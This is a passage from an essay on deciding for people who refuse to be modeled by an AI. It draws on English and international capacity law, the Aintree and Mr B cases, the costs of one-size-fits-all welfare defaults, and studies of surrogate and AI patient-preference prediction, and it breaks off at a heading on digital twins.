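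The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered replacing the best interests test with pure substituted judgment but saw several problems. A preference someone once stated is not a decision about her present situation, so other people would have to speculate about what she would decide. Her past and present wishes might conflict, and some people have never been able to make such decisions. The commission also worried about people who had been notoriously bad judges of certain matters. It proposed keeping the best interests test but requiring whoever applied it to try to see things as the patient did.

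Parliament adopted this almost unchanged as section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under section 4, nobody may decide what is best for a person merely from her age, appearance or condition. The person deciding has to consider whether she is likely to become able to decide for herself, and when. He must involve her as far as is practicable, and consult her carers and anyone she has named. As far as he can reasonably find out, he must also consider:

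- her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote down while she could still decide;
- the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision;
- anything else she would be likely to take into account.

The government's notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* describe the best-interests test as objective, not as substituted judgment, which means deciding as the person would have. None of the factors in the test has priority, though according to the notes, a person's well-considered written statements are likely to carry particular weight.

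A valid advance refusal that covers the situation is binding, as it was in Ontario, so the best-interests test in section 4 does not apply. The Act also lets people appoint an attorney to decide for them, but the attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document appointing them expressly says so.

*Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013) was the first case under the Act to reach the UK Supreme Court. David James, a professional musician for more than 50 years, entered the hospital in May 2012 and caught an infection there. By December he was on a ventilator after a stroke and a cardiac arrest. The hospital asked for a court declaration that, if he got worse, it could withhold resuscitation, kidney support, and strong drugs to raise his blood pressure. His family wanted doctors to keep trying, because he had been determined to beat cancer and they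 thought he would feel the same way now.

An independent specialist first advised that even James's existing treatment was inappropriate because he would never function as a musician again. At the time, James was kissing his wife when she leaned over him, smiling as he turned the pages of a newspaper, and appeared to enjoy videos on his son's phone. The specialist later withdrew his opinion. He had based it on a true and important fact about James, and an AI with an incomplete model of someone could make the same kind of mistake.

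The trial judge, Peter Jackson, refused the declaration. James then deteriorated badly, and the Court of Appeal granted it ten days before he died. One appeal judge thought that a court in doubt about a patient's wishes should assume he would choose as a reasonable person would. In the Supreme Court, Lady Hale rejected this. She wrote that the purpose of the test is to consider matters from the patient's own point of view, and that if he would find his life worthwhile, it is not for others to say that it is not worth living. She still thought the Court of Appeal had reached the right result, because James had become so much worse by then.

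Lady Hale did not think that a patient's wishes must always prevail. "We cannot always have what we want," she wrote. A patient can refuse a treatment but cannot order a doctor to provide one, and a court deciding for him has no greater power than he would have. But she thought it could not be in a patient's interests to give him food he dislikes when other, equally nutritious food is available.

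By analogy, Amir's refusal could stop the visits, but he could not demand a specially built silent house. If a silent house took no more resources to provide than an ordinary one, though, the AI would have no good reason to give him the ordinary one after he had asked for silence. A very capable AI might make many preferences as easy to meet as a choice between two dinners, and instructions would then achieve more than they do in a hospital.

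### Mr. B and the angels

Jackson had a harder decision in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), a Court of Protection case. Mr. B was 73 and had diabetes and a foot infection that had reached the bone. A surgeon expected him to die within a week or two unless doctors amputated. With the operation he might live about three years, by one doctor's very rough guess, but probably in a nursing home. His partner had died in a nursing home, and he did not want to live in one. He refused the operation. He had been mentally ill for half a century and heard the voices of the Virgin Mary and of angels, who had told him that he was going to heaven.

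Jackson found that Mr. B was not capable of making the decision. Mr. B thought his leg would get better with proper care, and he shut down any conversation about the alternatives. The judge therefore had to decide what was in his best interests. A psychiatrist favored the operation by a very fine margin, and so did the official who represented Mr. B in court. The hospital argued that Mr. B's wishes and religious beliefs deserved very little weight because they were closely connected with the illness that made him unable to decide.

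The judge visited Mr. B in the hospital, talked with him for over an hour, and refused to allow the operation. He would not set Mr. B's beliefs aside as symptoms, and wrote that imagining him without his illnesses and unusual beliefs made no more sense than speaking of "an unmusical Mozart." He also thought that forcing the operation would harm Mr. B. Doctors would have to sedate him to overcome his resistance, and afterward the missing foot would constantly remind him that they had ignored his wishes and, as he saw it, God's. The ruling fits Darwall's view that helping people realize their values is usually part of helping them.

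Under a guarantee that put health first, Mr. B would probably have lost his foot. Extrapolated volition might have led to the same result. He was wrong about his leg much as Fred was wrong about which box held the diamond. An AI that corrected this mistake in its model of him, and perhaps removed the voices, might have concluded that he would want the operation. It might also have concluded the opposite, because he had told the judge that he did not want the operation even if he was going to die. Jackson gave weight to the wishes Mr. B expressed from his hospital bed, and did not ask what a healthier version of him would say.

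To do this, the judge had to learn a great deal about Mr. B, whereas Malette's doctor needed only to read a card. The judge had two decades of medical history, reports from people who had interviewed Mr. B, and Mr. B's own account of his faith and losses. Mr. B seemed glad to explain himself, but someone who refuses to be modeled would presumably not want an AI to look into her life as thoroughly. As English law has moved toward the patient's own values, it has required other people to find out more about the patient.

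### The United Nations standard

In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the disability rights convention, rejects the best-interests standard for adults altogether. It says that if people have made significant efforts and still cannot determine what someone wants, they should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences." The committee also objects to tests of mental capacity, partly because they assume that assessors can accurately judge how a person's mind works. It defends people's right to take risks and make mistakes, and points out that those who decide for others usually gain access to a lot of personal information about them.

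Much of this would appeal to people who refuse to be modeled. But interpreting someone's will requires evidence about her, such as her past choices and what her friends remember, and if an AI does the interpreting, the result is hard to distinguish from a model of her. The committee also wants people to be free to refuse support with their decisions. If that freedom includes refusing interpretation, others might not know what she wants or be allowed to work it out. Her interests would then seem to be the only basis left for deciding.

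In 2015 the Law Commission suggested a milder change, under which English decision makers would assume that a person's wishes settle the matter unless there is good reason to depart from them. Jackson objected that in practice this would only start arguments about what counts as a good reason, and he thought that applying the existing Act properly was enough.

I think Series has the better of this disagreement on one point at least.

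Courts presume that staying alive is in a person's interests, and they have to explain any departure from that. Series points out that no such presumption protects a person's wishes, so a judge can set them aside without explaining why something else mattered more. In one case, a court authorized officials to enter the home of a woman with autism and mild learning disabilities and sterilize her by force, because another pregnancy would have put her health at serious risk. In another, a man with autism had to leave his mother's care for an "independent living" placement against his wishes. Series observes that the people courts override often have learning disabilities. Amir has reason to worry about a guarantee that takes his wishes into account without setting how much they count.

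Some supporters of the UN standard think it is never right to override a person's authentic wishes. Series expects that lawyers would then argue about which wishes are authentic, especially when following them would lead to a disturbing result. The hospital had already made a similar argument about Mr. B. Such a dispute would be especially unwelcome to someone who refuses to be modeled, because other people would have to examine her mind to settle it.

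Some laws and proposals compromise by giving weight to a person's current wishes but allowing exceptions. In British Columbia, representatives must follow those wishes if it is reasonable to do so, and an Irish law of 2015 requires people to carry them out as far as practicable. The Australian Law Reform Commission proposed overriding them only where necessary to prevent harm. These exceptions could lead to different results for Mr. B. His refusal might pass as reasonable, but following it did not prevent harm, because he was going to die.

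The disagreement continues. A 2018 UN corrigendum to *General comment no. 1* replaced the paragraph defining substitute decision-making, but not the one rejecting best interests. In England, the official online text of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, current to June 16, 2026, still carried a notice that changes might come into force later. Much of the recent debate among medical ethicists has been about whether AI should predict what patients would want. In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 publications and found more arguments against using AI this way than for it.

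They also describe a survey that gives a rough idea of how many people might refuse to be modeled. Researchers asked 1,169 people whether they would want doctors to use such a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide. Most said yes, but 15.2 percent were opposed. The question was hypothetical and concerned a medical tool, so the share who would refuse a very capable AI could be quite different.

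### How often instructions run out

Funer and Hempeler argue that a patient's stated wishes should outrank even a highly accurate prediction, partly because those wishes are direct evidence of what she wants. They also draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that writing an advance directive is an act of deciding as well as evidence of what the person wants. Even a good prediction is only evidence of what she would probably have decided. If this is right, someone who refuses to be modeled but leaves clear instructions loses nothing on the matters those instructions cover.

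Most people never write an advance directive, as Refolo and colleagues note, and existing directives often do not address the situation that arises. Many are also vague. A doctor cannot tell from a request for "no heroic measures" whether to treat pneumonia with antibiotics. Funer and Hempeler want more effort put into digital tools that help people think through their wishes and record them, but they concede that earlier programs like this have had mixed results.

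People who refuse to be modeled might do better than the average patient, since they have already thought about who should decide for them and have a strong reason to write down their wishes. An AI could help without learning about them individually by giving everyone the same list of common decisions, with the consequences of each answer, and leaving the completed form sealed until someone needs it. The list would have prompted Ruth to consider synthetic blood if it existed when she filled in the form. It would not have helped with anything invented later unless she revised her answers.

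Ruth could also name a person to decide for her, as the English Act allows. Her sister might know what she thinks about synthetic blood, and Ruth may not mind her sister understanding her. Ines might accept this too, because a friend can imagine what she would want without creating a conscious being and then deleting it. But relatives often guess wrong, and some people have nobody to ask. Mr. B had no next of kin and no visitors in the hospital.

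### What remains for a refuser who can speak

A serious weakness in the analogy is that all of these patients were unable to make the decision in question, while most people who refuse to be modeled can speak for themselves. A capable adult in England can refuse treatment for any reason or none, and nobody has to work out her best interests. An AI that followed the same rule would need a standard for deciding on people's behalf only when it could not ask them.

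The AI could also give her information. Extrapolation is supposed to correct mistakes such as Fred's, but if Fred is awake, the AI can tell him that the diamond is in box B. He will then ask for box B without anyone having modeled him. He might not believe the AI, and it would then have to persuade him without studying which arguments work on him. Still, telling people the facts would do a good part of what extrapolation is meant to do.

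She would still be unable to settle some things by instruction, including the many small decisions like those about Amir's lighting. If he asks the AI to dim the lights in his kitchen and it also dims the bedroom, it is predicting what he wants. He could tell it to dim the lights everywhere, but then he might not be able to see the stairs.

People also cannot ask for things they have never imagined. The woman who maps her drowned village can tell the AI to send her any old photographs of it that turn up, but she cannot ask for the kind of music that would have changed her life if she had known it existed. The AI could announce every kind of music to everyone, but she would be unlikely to find the right one in a list of millions. She also cannot write down what she would come to believe after fifty more years of growing up, which the most ambitious kind of extrapolation is supposed to find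 out.

The hardest cases are probably those in which a person can still speak but others doubt that they can still decide. Suppose that at 60 a man instructs the AI never to send him to a hospital, and that at 85, with dementia, he asks to go. Section 4 would require people to consider both wishes, but it doesn't rank them. If the AI always followed his latest request, a moment of confusion could override his earlier instructions. Any more careful rule requires somebody to judge whether he still understands what he is asking for. If the AI makes that judgment, it has to examine his mind, which he told it not to do, though he might let a human doctor make the judgment instead.

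## Who is badly served by defaults built for typical human needs?

Georgette Malette wanted ordinary medical care with one exception, which fit on a card. Amir's needs are harder to write down, because many are small and he may not have noticed them all. His guarantee consists of typical-needs defaults, meaning provisions designed around what most people need. How much he loses depends partly on how unusual he is, and at least as much on how easily he can change what he gets.

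### Normal functioning and equal shares

An AI with no information about a person's values can still draw on extensive knowledge of human bodies. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse defined health as normal functioning for the species. On his account, a person has a disease when some part of her, such as her heart, ears or immune system, contributes less to survival and reproduction than is typical for people of her age and sex. He thought biology could settle whether someone has a disease, but not whether the disease is bad for her.

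The bioethicist Norman Daniels built a theory of justice on this idea in *Just Health Care* (1985). Disease and disability narrow the range of lives a person could otherwise pursue in her society, and he argued that people owe each other health care because it protects that range. His theory would be convenient for anyone writing a welfare guarantee because it gives an objective ranking of needs, as Scanlon wanted, and a doctor can apply it to a patient without asking what matters most to her.

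A guarantee of health defined as normal functioning is awkward to apply to Amir. It would offer him treatment for autism if autism counts as a shortfall in normal functioning, and nothing for it otherwise. Neither would help him much, because he functions perfectly well in a quiet building but badly in a loud one.

In *Equality of What?*, the 1979 lecture in which he proposed basic capabilities, Sen discussed how to divide resources when one person has a severe disability. A utilitarian who wants the largest total satisfaction might give this person less income than others, because he gets less enjoyment out of each dollar. Rawls's theory gives him nothing extra for the disability. Sen rejected both answers, because someone who uses a wheelchair needs more money than other people to get around equally well. He later described many other reasons why the same goods let some people do more than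 others, including climate, pregnancy, local diseases, and what a person has to own in her community to appear in public without shame.

A guarantee could promise everyone the same result instead of the same goods. If it promised everyone enough food to be well nourished, the AI would give a large laborer more than a small clerk. It would have to learn each person's weight and how hard she works, which many refusers might not mind. A promise of enough company not to be lonely is harder to keep without inferring how someone feels, unless the AI takes her word for it.

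### Disability as difference

Under a guarantee built on normal functioning, being unlike other people counts as a shortfall to make up. Elizabeth Barnes argued in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disability is often a "mere difference," meaning that it does not by itself make people worse off overall. She accepted that it makes some things harder or impossible, but being a man makes pregnancy impossible, and people don't conclude from this that men are worse off overall. In her view, much of the disadvantage that disabled people suffer comes from how others treat them.

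The main objection concerns causing disability. If blind people are no worse off than sighted people, it is hard to explain why blinding someone would be terrible. Barnes answered that it would be an unjustified interference, and that people who become disabled usually go through a painful adjustment. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, in *Disability and Mere Difference* (2016), argued that her view still has implausible implications. Newborn babies are the difficult case, because a baby blinded at birth would not have to give up a sighted life. If interference is the whole problem, the same objection would seem to apply equally to curing a baby born blind, which few parents would accept.

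The objection seems stronger for some conditions than for others. Chronic pain is hard to regard as a mere difference, but many deaf people value a language and community they would not otherwise have. Barnes also limited her argument to physical disability, so applying it to autism goes beyond what she claimed.

People writing a guarantee may not need to decide whether adults should get a treatment or a changed environment, because the AI could offer both and let each person choose. But a list of typical needs might include only the treatment. Amir, for example, wants fewer crowds and would turn down a drug that made them bearable.

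### The cost of a single default

A little mathematics shows who pays for a default. Let x be the amount of something that suits a person best, such as hours of company a day, and let d be the amount that everyone gets. Suppose that her loss is the square of the difference, (x − d)², so that being two hours off is four times as bad as being one hour off. If people's ideal amounts have mean μ and variance σ², the average loss is:

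σ² + (μ − d)²

The second term is zero when d equals μ, so the best single default is the mean, and the average loss is then the variance. A person three standard deviations from the mean loses (3σ)², or nine times the average. If ideal amounts follow a bell curve, the 5 percent of people more than two standard deviations from the mean bear about a quarter of the total loss, while the 68 percent within one standard deviation bear about a fifth.

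These results assume that loss grows with the square of the distance from the default. If loss instead grows in proportion to distance, the best default is the median, and a person three standard deviations from it loses a little under four times the average. For some needs, loss doesn't follow a smooth curve at all. For example, most people enjoy peanut sauce, but it could kill the few who have a severe peanut allergy.

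The mean is also the wrong choice when too much of something does no harm. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), the Air Force researcher Gilbert Daniels gave the example of a doorway. If it were built to the height of the average man, about half of all men would have to stoop. A doorway built for men of 6 feet 1 inch lets 95 percent of Air Force personnel through upright, and the shorter ones lose nothing. Many parts of a guarantee could work like this. A large supply of food does not hurt people with small appetites, as long as they can choose how much to eat. Noise and company are different, because the level that suits Amir's neighbors is painful to him and the level that suits him would leave them lonely.

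People also differ in more than one way. If half of all people are typical on each of ten traits, and the traits are independent, then (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, are typical on all ten. Nearly everyone is unusual in some respect, and so would lose something under a guarantee made entirely of defaults.

### Looking for the average airman

Daniels tested this on 4,063 men who flew for the US Air Force. He picked ten measurements that matter for clothing out of the 132 that Hertzberg, Churchill and Daniels later published in *Anthropometry Of Flying Personnel* (1954). He found 1,055 men of about average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. Of those 302, 143 also had an average sleeve length, and 28 of them were average on the next two measurements as well. Two men were average on the first nine measurements, and neither was average on the tenth.

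The result depends on what "average" means. Daniels counted a man as approximately average if he was within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, though rounding made the limits slightly wider. For most of the measurements, that range covered about 25 to 30 percent of the men. He admitted that any definition was arbitrary, but said his range was at least as wide as a full clothing size. If he had counted the middle half of the men on each measurement as average, the calculation above predicts that about four of the 4,063 would have passed all ten.

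It would probably have been more than four, because body measurements are related. If they were independent, only about six men would have been average on all of the first five, based on how many were average on each one. The actual number was 28, since tall men tend to have long arms and legs. Human needs may be related too. Someone who can't bear noise may also be sensitive to light and smells. That would make people who are typical in every way more common than one in a thousand, but it would also concentrate the losses on people like Amir.

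Daniels's finding applies to needs only by analogy, and one difference is that a poor fit in one part of a guarantee doesn't ruin the rest. A person who dislikes her meals can still enjoy her house, whereas a flight suit that is too tight in the chest is useless even if the sleeves fit perfectly.

### How outsiders rate disabled lives

Defaults depend on what their designers think people need, and people judge unfamiliar lives poorly. *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999), based on interviews with 153 people with disabilities, reports that 54.3 percent of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent, although most outsiders would have thought their daily lives undesirable. Many doctors share the outsiders' view. In *Physicians' Perceptions of People With Disability and Their Health*, a 2021 survey of 714 practicing US physicians,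 82.4 percent said that people with significant disability have a worse quality of life than nondisabled people. The two findings are compatible, since nearly half of the interviewees with moderate to serious disabilities did not call their quality of life good or excellent, and the physicians were comparing disabled people with nondisabled people.

The gap is more striking for locked-in syndrome, in which a person is conscious but almost completely paralyzed and often communicates by moving her eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues asked members of a French patients' association to rate their lives from −5, the worst period they had ever had, to +5, the best period before their illness. Of the 65 patients whose answers were analyzed, 47 rated their lives at zero or above, which the researchers counted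 as happy, and the median in this group was +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

These patients were probably better off than most. The researchers invited 168 people, of whom 77 never replied and 26 left out answers the analysis required. Those 26 were less educated and in more pain than the patients who remained. All of the patients belonged to an association. Helpers wrote down their answers, so some patients may have been reluctant to complain in front of people they depended on. If everyone missing from the analysis was unhappy, the share who were happy would fall from 72 percent of those analyzed to 28 percent of those invited. That assumption is extreme, but even 28 percent would surprise many people.

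Even among the happy patients, only about half wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped, and 58 percent of all patients who answered did not want it. *A European survey on attitudes towards pain and end-of-life issues* found a similar split among outsiders on a related question, with 56 percent of 3,332 people at conferences saying they would not want to be kept alive with locked-in syndrome. An outsider who overlooked the patients' happiness might still have guessed that most who answered did not want to be resuscitated.

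Perhaps patients are happy because they have learned to expect less. Bruno and colleagues tried to limit this effect by having patients compare the present with their own past instead of with other patients. People who had been locked in for longer were happier, which fits gradual adaptation but would also fit unhappy patients dying sooner.

The survey also suggests what a guarantee might leave out. Happy and unhappy patients did not differ noticeably in income, physical care, or whether they lived at home. The unhappy ones were more anxious and less satisfied with their recreation and their ability to get around in the community. These are associations in a small group, but an outsider drafting a guarantee for paralyzed people would probably put nursing care first and might omit outings altogether. Knowing a patient personally does not fully solve this problem. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama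 (2023) note in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that earlier studies found patients' quality of life to be better than even their caregivers and relatives assumed.

### Gifts and food boxes

Economists have tried to measure what goods are worth to people who didn't choose them. In *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas*, Waldfogel (1993) asked Yale students what their holiday gifts had cost and what the gifts were worth to them, leaving out sentimental value. In one survey, 86 students estimated that friends and family had spent an average of $438 on each of them, but they would have paid only $313 for the same gifts. In a second survey, he asked for the smallest amount of cash students would take instead, a question that usually produces higher values, and the loss was smaller. He concluded that gift-giving destroys between 10 percent and a third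 of the gifts' value, even after people exchange the ones they don't want.

The loss depended on the giver. Gifts from friends were worth about 99 percent of their price to the students, though with a wide margin of error, and gifts from parents about 86 percent. Gifts from grandparents, aunts and uncles were worth less than two-thirds of their price. Grandparents seemed to know this, since 42 percent of their gifts were cash or gift certificates.

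Counting sentimental value could reverse the result. econlife's *The Gift Giving Debate* (2019) describes an auction experiment in which two other economists counted it and concluded that gifts added as much as 35 percent to value. Few people would feel sentimental about an AI's standard provisions, so this would add little to their value. But the AI would mostly supply food and medicine, which are easier to choose for a stranger than a sweater is.

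An experiment in rural Mexico is closer to a welfare guarantee. Cunha (2012), in *Testing Paternalism*, studied a government program that gave poor households a monthly box of ten foods. Nutritionists chose the contents, and large and small households got the same box. Researchers randomly assigned about 200 villages to three groups, in which eligible households received the box, 150 pesos in cash, or nothing. The box was worth about 205 pesos at local prices, so Cunha adjusted for the difference when he compared total consumption.

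Families who got the box did not eat significantly more food overall than they would have with cash of equal value, but they ate different food. The beans made little difference, because most families would have bought at least that many anyway. The powdered milk made more difference, since about 82 percent of the households with cash consumed none. On average, the box led families to consume about 57 pesos more of the ten foods than the cash did, or 28 percent of the value of the box. Their loss was presumably smaller than that, because even unwanted milk has some value.

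The families also gained little from the government's judgment. Children in the villages with boxes were more likely to get the recommended amounts of iron and zinc, probably from the fortified milk, but after about a year Cunha found little difference in their health. The families with cash had not spent it on alcohol and tobacco, which officials often fear will happen. Delivering the box also cost at least 18 percent more than delivering the money.

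The loss was small partly because families could sell or give away what they did not want from the box, and because those who got powdered milk bought less liquid milk. The aid also equaled only about 12 percent of what a household had been consuming. If an AI supplied nearly everything a person used, she would have much less room to make such adjustments. The small loss is also an average, and Cunha found that the mismatch varied widely from one household to another.

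### Would a menu be enough?

A guarantee that offers several options can serve the average person much better than one with a single standard level. Suppose the AI offers three levels of something, placed to minimize the average loss, where a person's loss is the squared distance between his ideal amount and the nearest level. If ideal amounts follow a bell curve, the average loss falls by about 81 percent. A person three standard deviations from the mean also gains, as his loss falls from 9σ² to about 3.2σ². But he now loses nearly 17 times the average instead of nine times, because the levels are placed near where most people are. To serve him well, designers would have to place a level near him on purpose, even though hardly anyone else would use it.

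Where possible, it is better to let people adjust a setting themselves than to give them a fixed list of options. A person who can set the heat in her own room needs no default, and the AI does not have to predict anything about her. Money gives her similar control, if someone is willing to make what she wants to buy.

Menus become unwieldy when needs interact. A person can choose among three options for each of ten needs by answering ten separate questions, unless the choices affect each other. Thick walls that keep out noise, for example, may require a ventilation system that hums. The menu may then have to cover as many as 59,049 combinations. Daniels had the same problem with body measurements. He told engineers that his laboratory could not publish descriptions covering several measurements at once, because the number of combinations was practically infinite, but that they could telephone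 for a custom solution.

Some people cannot or do not use a menu, including babies, people with advanced dementia, and some adults who fully understand their situation. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 participants reported being in pain, and most of those 25 said they had not told the clinical staff. Eighteen of the 25 were receiving some treatment, but they described it as only moderately effective, and 14 were willing to try other methods, such as hypnosis or meditation. Even a short request takes effort when a person has to spell out each word with her eyes. Menus therefore best serve confident people with ordinary speech, who would probably have gotten what they wanted anyway.

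Menus pose a further problem for people who refuse to be modeled, because a long record of someone's choices starts to resemble a model of them. An AI that knew every setting in Amir's home could infer a lot about his mind. To respect his refusal, it would have to apply the settings without drawing further conclusions from them, and he would have to trust it to do so.

### The generic human

Yudkowsky briefly considered replacing real people with a generic one. He worried that most people's extrapolated volitions might turn out to be selfish or cruel. In that case, the programmers could switch the system off before it acted and try again by extrapolating "an idealized generic human," possibly one with a push toward altruism, or an imaginary civilization of genetically diverse and unusually nice people. He thought programmers should have about three tries at most, because otherwise they could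 keep going until they found a result that suited themselves.

He proposed this as a fallback for all of humankind, not specifically for refusers. But an AI that could not model a particular person might well substitute a generic human. Designing for a human who wanted the average amount of everything would be like cutting a uniform for a man who is average on all ten measurements. The imaginary civilization would be better for Amir, because some of its members could be autistic. The AI could work out what range of homes such a varied population would want, build the whole range, and let him pick. It could not choose for him by deciding which imaginary person he most resembled, because that would be modeling him.

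Another passage in the same essay is more worrying for Amir. Yudkowsky's doubts about deferring to a baby's own volition extended to people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, who might not want what most people would consider rescue. He wrote that humankind might define a range of acceptable starting states for a mind and require any mind outside the range to grow into it, as a six-year-old has to grow up before deciding what to do next. He mentioned autistic people alongside infants as minds that some believers in individual rights might want to leave alone in private universes. He was speculating, and he also imagined a later civilization that asks who we are to judge such minds. He wanted extrapolated humankind to make the decision.

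Unlike an infant, an autistic adult such as Amir can say what he wants. But if people defined the acceptable range by typical functioning, he might fall outside it, and others could describe altering his mind as helping him grow. A guarantee could rule this out for adults by extending the right to decline treatment to any change to their minds. An autistic child would be harder to protect, because children have to grow up and somebody has to decide what that means for them.

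### Amir's apartment

Suppose that ten features of Amir's building matter to its residents, and that his ideal is three standard deviations from the default on four of them: noise, light, smells and visitors. If the average loss on each feature is one unit, Amir loses nine units on each of those four. Assuming he loses one unit on each of the other six, his total loss is 42 units, compared with ten for his average neighbor.

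He can also ask for changes. If each request permanently fixes one feature and takes one unit of trouble, four requests lower his total from 42 to 10, which leaves him no worse off than a neighbor who has never asked for anything. If each request takes five units, because he has to explain himself to a stranger or repeat it every month, his total is 26. For someone as unusual as Amir, the trouble of asking can matter more than the quality of the default. A wall switch that requires no explanation and settings that stay as he left them would help him more than a slightly better default.

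This assumes that Amir knows what is wrong. He may sleep badly for years without realizing that the hum of the ventilation is the cause. The AI could tell every tenant what commonly disturbs sleep and offer each a week with the ventilation off. With a model of Amir, it might identify the hum on the first night, if such models are accurate about unusual people. With general advice, he might find the cause by the third or fourth experiment, or give up before then.

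He also can't change everything by himself. His neighbors like music in the courtyard, which he has to cross to get home. If thirty other people in the city want silence, the AI could advertise a quiet building for them to share without modeling any of them. If Amir is the only one, he can have thick walls and a separate entrance, but he will probably still hear the music when he opens a window.

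## How much would a model of the individual add?

A model of Amir might have identified the hum in his ventilation on the first night. How much he loses by refusing one depends on how good it would have been. The guarantee may leave him much worse off than a perfect model would, but about as well off as the models researchers have built so far would, or possibly better off. A far more capable AI would probably build a model somewhere between the two, but nobody knows how close to perfect it would be.

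### The limits of a perfect model

With a perfect model of the woman who maps her drowned village, the AI could pick out, from millions of recordings, the music that would change her life. With a perfect model of Ruth, it could find out whether she would accept the synthetic blood in the ambulance. But she may never have decided what she thinks about synthetic blood, and then the model would only show that she was undecided.

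People's answers also change from week to week. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, analyzed a survey that asked about 2,000 Americans the same questions twice, usually about four weeks apart. They subtracted the average answer to each question to isolate how far each person differed from the average. About 61 percent of the variation in those differences was stable between the two surveys. The other 39 percent was noise, which they assume no model could predict.

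Suppose the answers were settings in people's apartments, and changes in them reflected real changes in what people wanted rather than carelessness. Using the squared measure of loss, a perfect model of each person's stable preferences would reduce the average loss from a single default by 61 percent. People who adjusted the settings themselves each day would lose only the effort of doing so.

### Guessing what a patient would choose

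To test how well people predict each other's choices, medical researchers describe an illness to someone who can still decide for himself, ask which treatments he would want, and have the person who would decide for him guess his answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2006 review of 16 studies with 2,595 such pairs, found that the guesses were right 68 percent of the time. Howard et al. give a range of 54 to 68 percent for questions on which random guessing would have been right half the time. If Ruth leaves the decision about synthetic blood to her sister, there is a considerable risk that her sister will get it wrong.

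When predicting what treatment an incapacitated patient would want, at least, knowing the person for decades seems to add little to knowing what people in general want. The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed predicting a patient's wishes from facts such as age, gender and insurance status, using a large survey of what other people say they would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) reports that a preliminary version was already as accurate as the people who usually decide for the patient.

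*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested three ways of predicting whether a person would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The participants were 1,811 people in a Swiss survey on aging. One predictor used only demographic facts, another used information that hospitals would probably have on file, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 percent. How impressive that is depends on how evenly the participants were split. If 65 percent of them wanted resuscitation, predicting yes for everyone would be right 65 percent of the time.

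Language models have reached similar scores. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, used real answers from people with a history of cancer to generate 50 simulated patients, who chose between pairs of treatments that differed in survival, side effects, and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5 percent accuracy. In a later study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same team noted that such results came from data in which patients had similar preferences. They generated 605 simulated kidney patients with more varied preferences, and GPT-4 predicted their choices with 75.5 percent accuracy after seeing one earlier choice and 80 percent after seeing five. But simulated patients choose according to a formula with some randomness added, and real people may be harder to predict.

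### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

Predictions from demographic facts have a moral weakness even when they are right. A patient might reasonably object to doctors letting her die because most women of her age and background would want that. To meet this objection, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes further training a language model on the patient's own emails, treatment decisions, answers to medical questionnaires and similar material. The paper describes S, a woman of 26 in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Statistics might suggest that most women like her would refuse further tube feeding, while her own writing might show that she would want it to continue. A personalized predictor is supposed to help most when a patient's wishes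 differ from those of her demographic group.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that such a predictor isn't worth using whether or not S's messages contain good evidence of what she would want. If they do, her family can read them, and training a model on them only makes the evidence worse, because it removes when she wrote something, to whom, and whether she was joking. If they don't, the model relies on patterns from the general population but still writes in her style, so her family may mistake a statistical guess for her own opinion.

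Marchegiani would have the AI search a patient's messages for relevant passages and show them word for word, with dates and sources. This might suit some people who refuse to be modeled. Ruth could leave a folder of letters and let the AI show her sister what she had written about blood, without predicting anything. The AI would still have to sort the passages into those for and against the treatment, which takes some interpretation. Searching everything she had written would also be far more intrusive than reading a card.

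The dilemma is too strict, however, because a lot of evidence about people bears on their preferences without stating them. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people made a series of choices about who should receive a kidney. A small neural network trained on 20 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 82 percent accuracy. None of the 20 stated the answer to the next one, and a relative who read them would have had trouble weighing them all, so reading the evidence directly would not have replaced the network. These choices were about strangers, though, not the person's own treatment. Language models given the same 20 examples improved little or not at all, so Marchegiani may still be right about the kind of predictor she was criticizing.

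Other critics doubt that language models are reliable enough for hospitals. Small changes in a question's wording, such as how polite it is, can change a model's answer. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply that people are also sensitive to wording, and that only experiments can show whether people or models do better. They concede that nobody can fully check a prediction about an unconscious patient. She may die without waking, and if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Researchers can test predictors only on people who can still answer.

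In some early results, models agree with people more often than relatives do. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* project reports that an early prototype agreed with participants 86.7 percent of the time. But the system asks people about their priorities and shows them how each one affects its suggestions, so it does much of what a good form for recording instructions would do.

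Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a predictor of this kind 18 years after the first proposal. They blame the design, because the predictors produce a few general preferences and apply them regardless of the setting or the time available. This is a known weakness of advance directives too. A prediction that Ruth would refuse "blood" would be no more useful in the ambulance than the card that says so.

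### Digital twins

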